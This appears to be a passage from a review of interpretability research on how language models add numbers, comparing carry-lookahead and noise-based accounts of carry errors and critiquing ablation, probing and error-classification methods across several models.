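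The close match in overall accuracy is partly a coincidence. The 97.4% figure is calculated as if all 19 possible sums of two digits were equally common, but with random digits a sum of 9 occurs one time in ten. Under the rule, half of these cases fail, while Mistral failed on 26% of them. The two simplifications cancel because 1/19 × 50% and 1/10 × 26% are both about 2.6%.

The rule also predicts that the answer will be 100 too low in the fourth row and 100 too high in the fifth. The paper reports only whether the digit was correct, so this prediction remains unchecked.

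Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits in one token, made no errors on the two difficult sets. Its accuracy dropped only on six-digit sums such as 111,382+111,634, where a carry from the tens has to pass through the hundreds into the preceding token. The model can evidently handle a chain of carries within a token, so its failures on long sums are weak evidence about how it adds 47 and 38 in one step.

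### Noise near the point where a carry begins

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose a more gradual account for a newer model, Qwen3-4B. For each digit of the answer, they define a carry potential Φ, which is the combined value of everything further right, measured in units of that digit. For the hundreds digit of 123+392+136, the remaining parts make 23+92+36 = 151, so Φ is 1.51 and the carry is 1. They assume that the model estimates Φ with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ and then rounds down. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a wrong carry is

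P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1−δ)/σ)

Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers missed carries, and the second covers carries added where none is due. With σ = 0.05, the model should miss the carry 34% of the time at Φ = 1.02 and 2% of the time at Φ = 1.10, and should almost never err at Φ = 1.50.

On 10,000 sums of three numbers, errors peaked near whole values of Φ, and the formula explained 80% of the variance in the error rate. But the researchers fitted σ to the same errors, and refitted it for four operands (0.12) and five (0.25). Only the location of the peaks is therefore a real prediction, since their height and width depend on the fitted σ. The comparison also includes only digits that were off by one.

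The lookahead rule and the noise account both predict errors on 147+255, but their predictions differ for 151+251, which also equals 402. Φ for the hundreds digit is 1.02 in both sums, so the noise account predicts equally many errors on each. Under the lookahead rule, 151+251 should be easy because its tens digits sum to 10 and produce a carry whatever the units are.

The results for Mistral and Gemma already provide some evidence on this point. If the digits were random, the tens digits add up to exactly 10 in about a fifth of the sums whose tens carry by themselves. If these sums had failed as often as those in the fourth row, each model would have made about four or five errors on that set. Mistral made none and Gemma made one, which favours the lookahead rule in those two models, but Qwen3-4B may work differently.

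An example from Wen and colleagues also shows why researchers should classify errors by the first wrong digit instead of the numerical difference. Qwen answered 1,315,289,000,060 when the correct sum was 1,315,288,899,060. The difference of 101,000 fits none of the simple faults, but the first wrong digit is one too high, in the millions, where Φ is 0.90. The model apparently added a carry that should not have been there, then continued with digits consistent with that carry. To exclude such later errors, Wen and colleagues stopped each answer at its first wrong digit. They also always took the most probable token, so none of the errors came from random sampling.

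### Carry errors in larger models

Bie and colleagues sorted the errors of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models by whether the first wrong digit was too high or too low, and by the total of the column to its right. The two most common combinations by far were a digit one too high next to a column that sums to 9, and a digit one too low next to a column that sums to 10. Errors near a carry threshold should produce this pattern, and a general loss of precision would not explain it.

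However, their column totals include the incoming carry. The tens digits add to 9 in 147+255, plus a carry, and to 10 in 151+251, with no carry, so both tens columns count as 10. Distinguishing the lookahead rule from the noise account would require sorting the same errors by the original digits.

Many other errors came from misaligned operands. For 555,555+123,456, a model that shifts the first number by one place computes 5,555,550+123,456 and gets 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which a random answer would do only about 0.002% of the time. Misalignment accounted for most of the errors made by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were carry errors. A misaligned answer isn't evidence for either an algorithm or an ensemble, because both would fail if given the wrong pairs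 of digits.

Together, the two classes cover 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The classes describe these errors well, but the researchers seem to have defined the classes while exploring the same answers, so the percentages don't measure how well the classes predict new errors. Applying the unchanged definitions to newer models would measure that.

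*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) uses separate test sets for sums that carry into the hundreds, such as 289+173, and sums that don't, such as 241+320. The paper reports that the small models' remaining errors depend systematically on these carries.

Such comparisons must include the sums a model gets right as well as those it gets wrong. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) found that almost all of a model's failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. But more than 98% of random 20-digit sums contain two carries in a row, so nearly all the random sums a model got right would contain them too.

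### Getting errors from a model that rarely makes them

Llama-3-8B makes only about three errors in 100 single-token additions, and Nikankin and colleagues did not report its wrong answers. One way to get more evidence is to record the model's second most probable answer on sums it gets right. If 75 is usually the runner-up for 47+38 but 88 is rarely the runner-up for 42+36, the model is closer to missing carries than to adding unneeded ones.

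Random sampling also produces more errors, but many of them would only show that the model sometimes chooses a less probable token. The way researchers extract answers can distort the recorded errors too. Bie and colleagues take the string of digits closest to the correct sum, which favours small errors when a response contains several numbers. They also count "1 234" as wrong when the answer is 1234.

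Researchers can also damage the model on purpose. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, did this with an older model, GPT-2-XL, after fine-tuning it to add numbers up to 260 with 99.7% accuracy. They treated the scores of the number tokens as a sum of waves. Slow waves, with periods above about 10, indicate the rough size of the answer, and fast waves indicate properties such as its last digit. Removing one kind of wave from the outputs of the attention or MLP blocks left the following accuracy:

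| Blocks | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing slow waves from the MLPs' output made the model's answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100, while removing fast waves from attention's output made them wrong by less than 6. These errors are expected if the model loses information about the answer's size in the first case and its last digit in the second. They also follow partly from the filter itself, because waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 give the same score to 85, 95 and 105 no matter how the model did the calculation. An ensemble of range rules and last-digit rules would fail in the same way. The experiment therefore shows which blocks supply each kind of information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses an ensemble or a single algorithm.

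Zhou and colleagues also examined natural errors in other models of that period. Multiples of ten made up 73% of the errors in Phi-2, 87% in PaLM-2, 93% in GPT-J and 100% in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They suggest that all these models use Fourier features. But a missed carry also produces an error that is a multiple of ten, and the reported figures don't separate answers that were too high from those that were too low. Errors of 20 or 50 would be better evidence for Fourier features, since a single missed carry can't produce them.

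### What induced errors can and cannot show

Partial ablation, which weakens a group of components instead of removing it, can produce hundreds of errors while leaving most answers correct. Researchers can choose the sums in advance, half with carries and half without, and predict which answers will change. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar result in small networks, using activation swaps instead of partial ablation. Swaps that changed only the carry that determines a digit flipped that digit and no others, while control swaps between sums of the same class did not flip it.

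Induced errors depend on which component researchers damage. Turning down a carry component will cause missed carries even in a model whose natural errors all come from misaligned tokens. Later components may also repair some of the damage, and the unusual activations it produces can cause mistakes in components that normally work. As a control, researchers can turn down random components until accuracy falls by the same amount, then compare both sets of errors with the model's natural ones.

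Wen and colleagues also tried to repair Qwen's natural errors. They used probes to read the column sum and the carry from its activations, and corrected the digit when it did not fit them. Accuracy was 86.7% with both readings, 90.5% when they replaced the column-sum reading with the true value, and 96.0% when they replaced the carry reading instead, so the carry reading was the less reliable of the two. They also pushed activations along a direction linked to the carry. Two wrong answers close to a threshold became correct after pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3, while two correct answers changed only after pushes of about 0.5. Their account predicts this order, but the evidence is only four examples.
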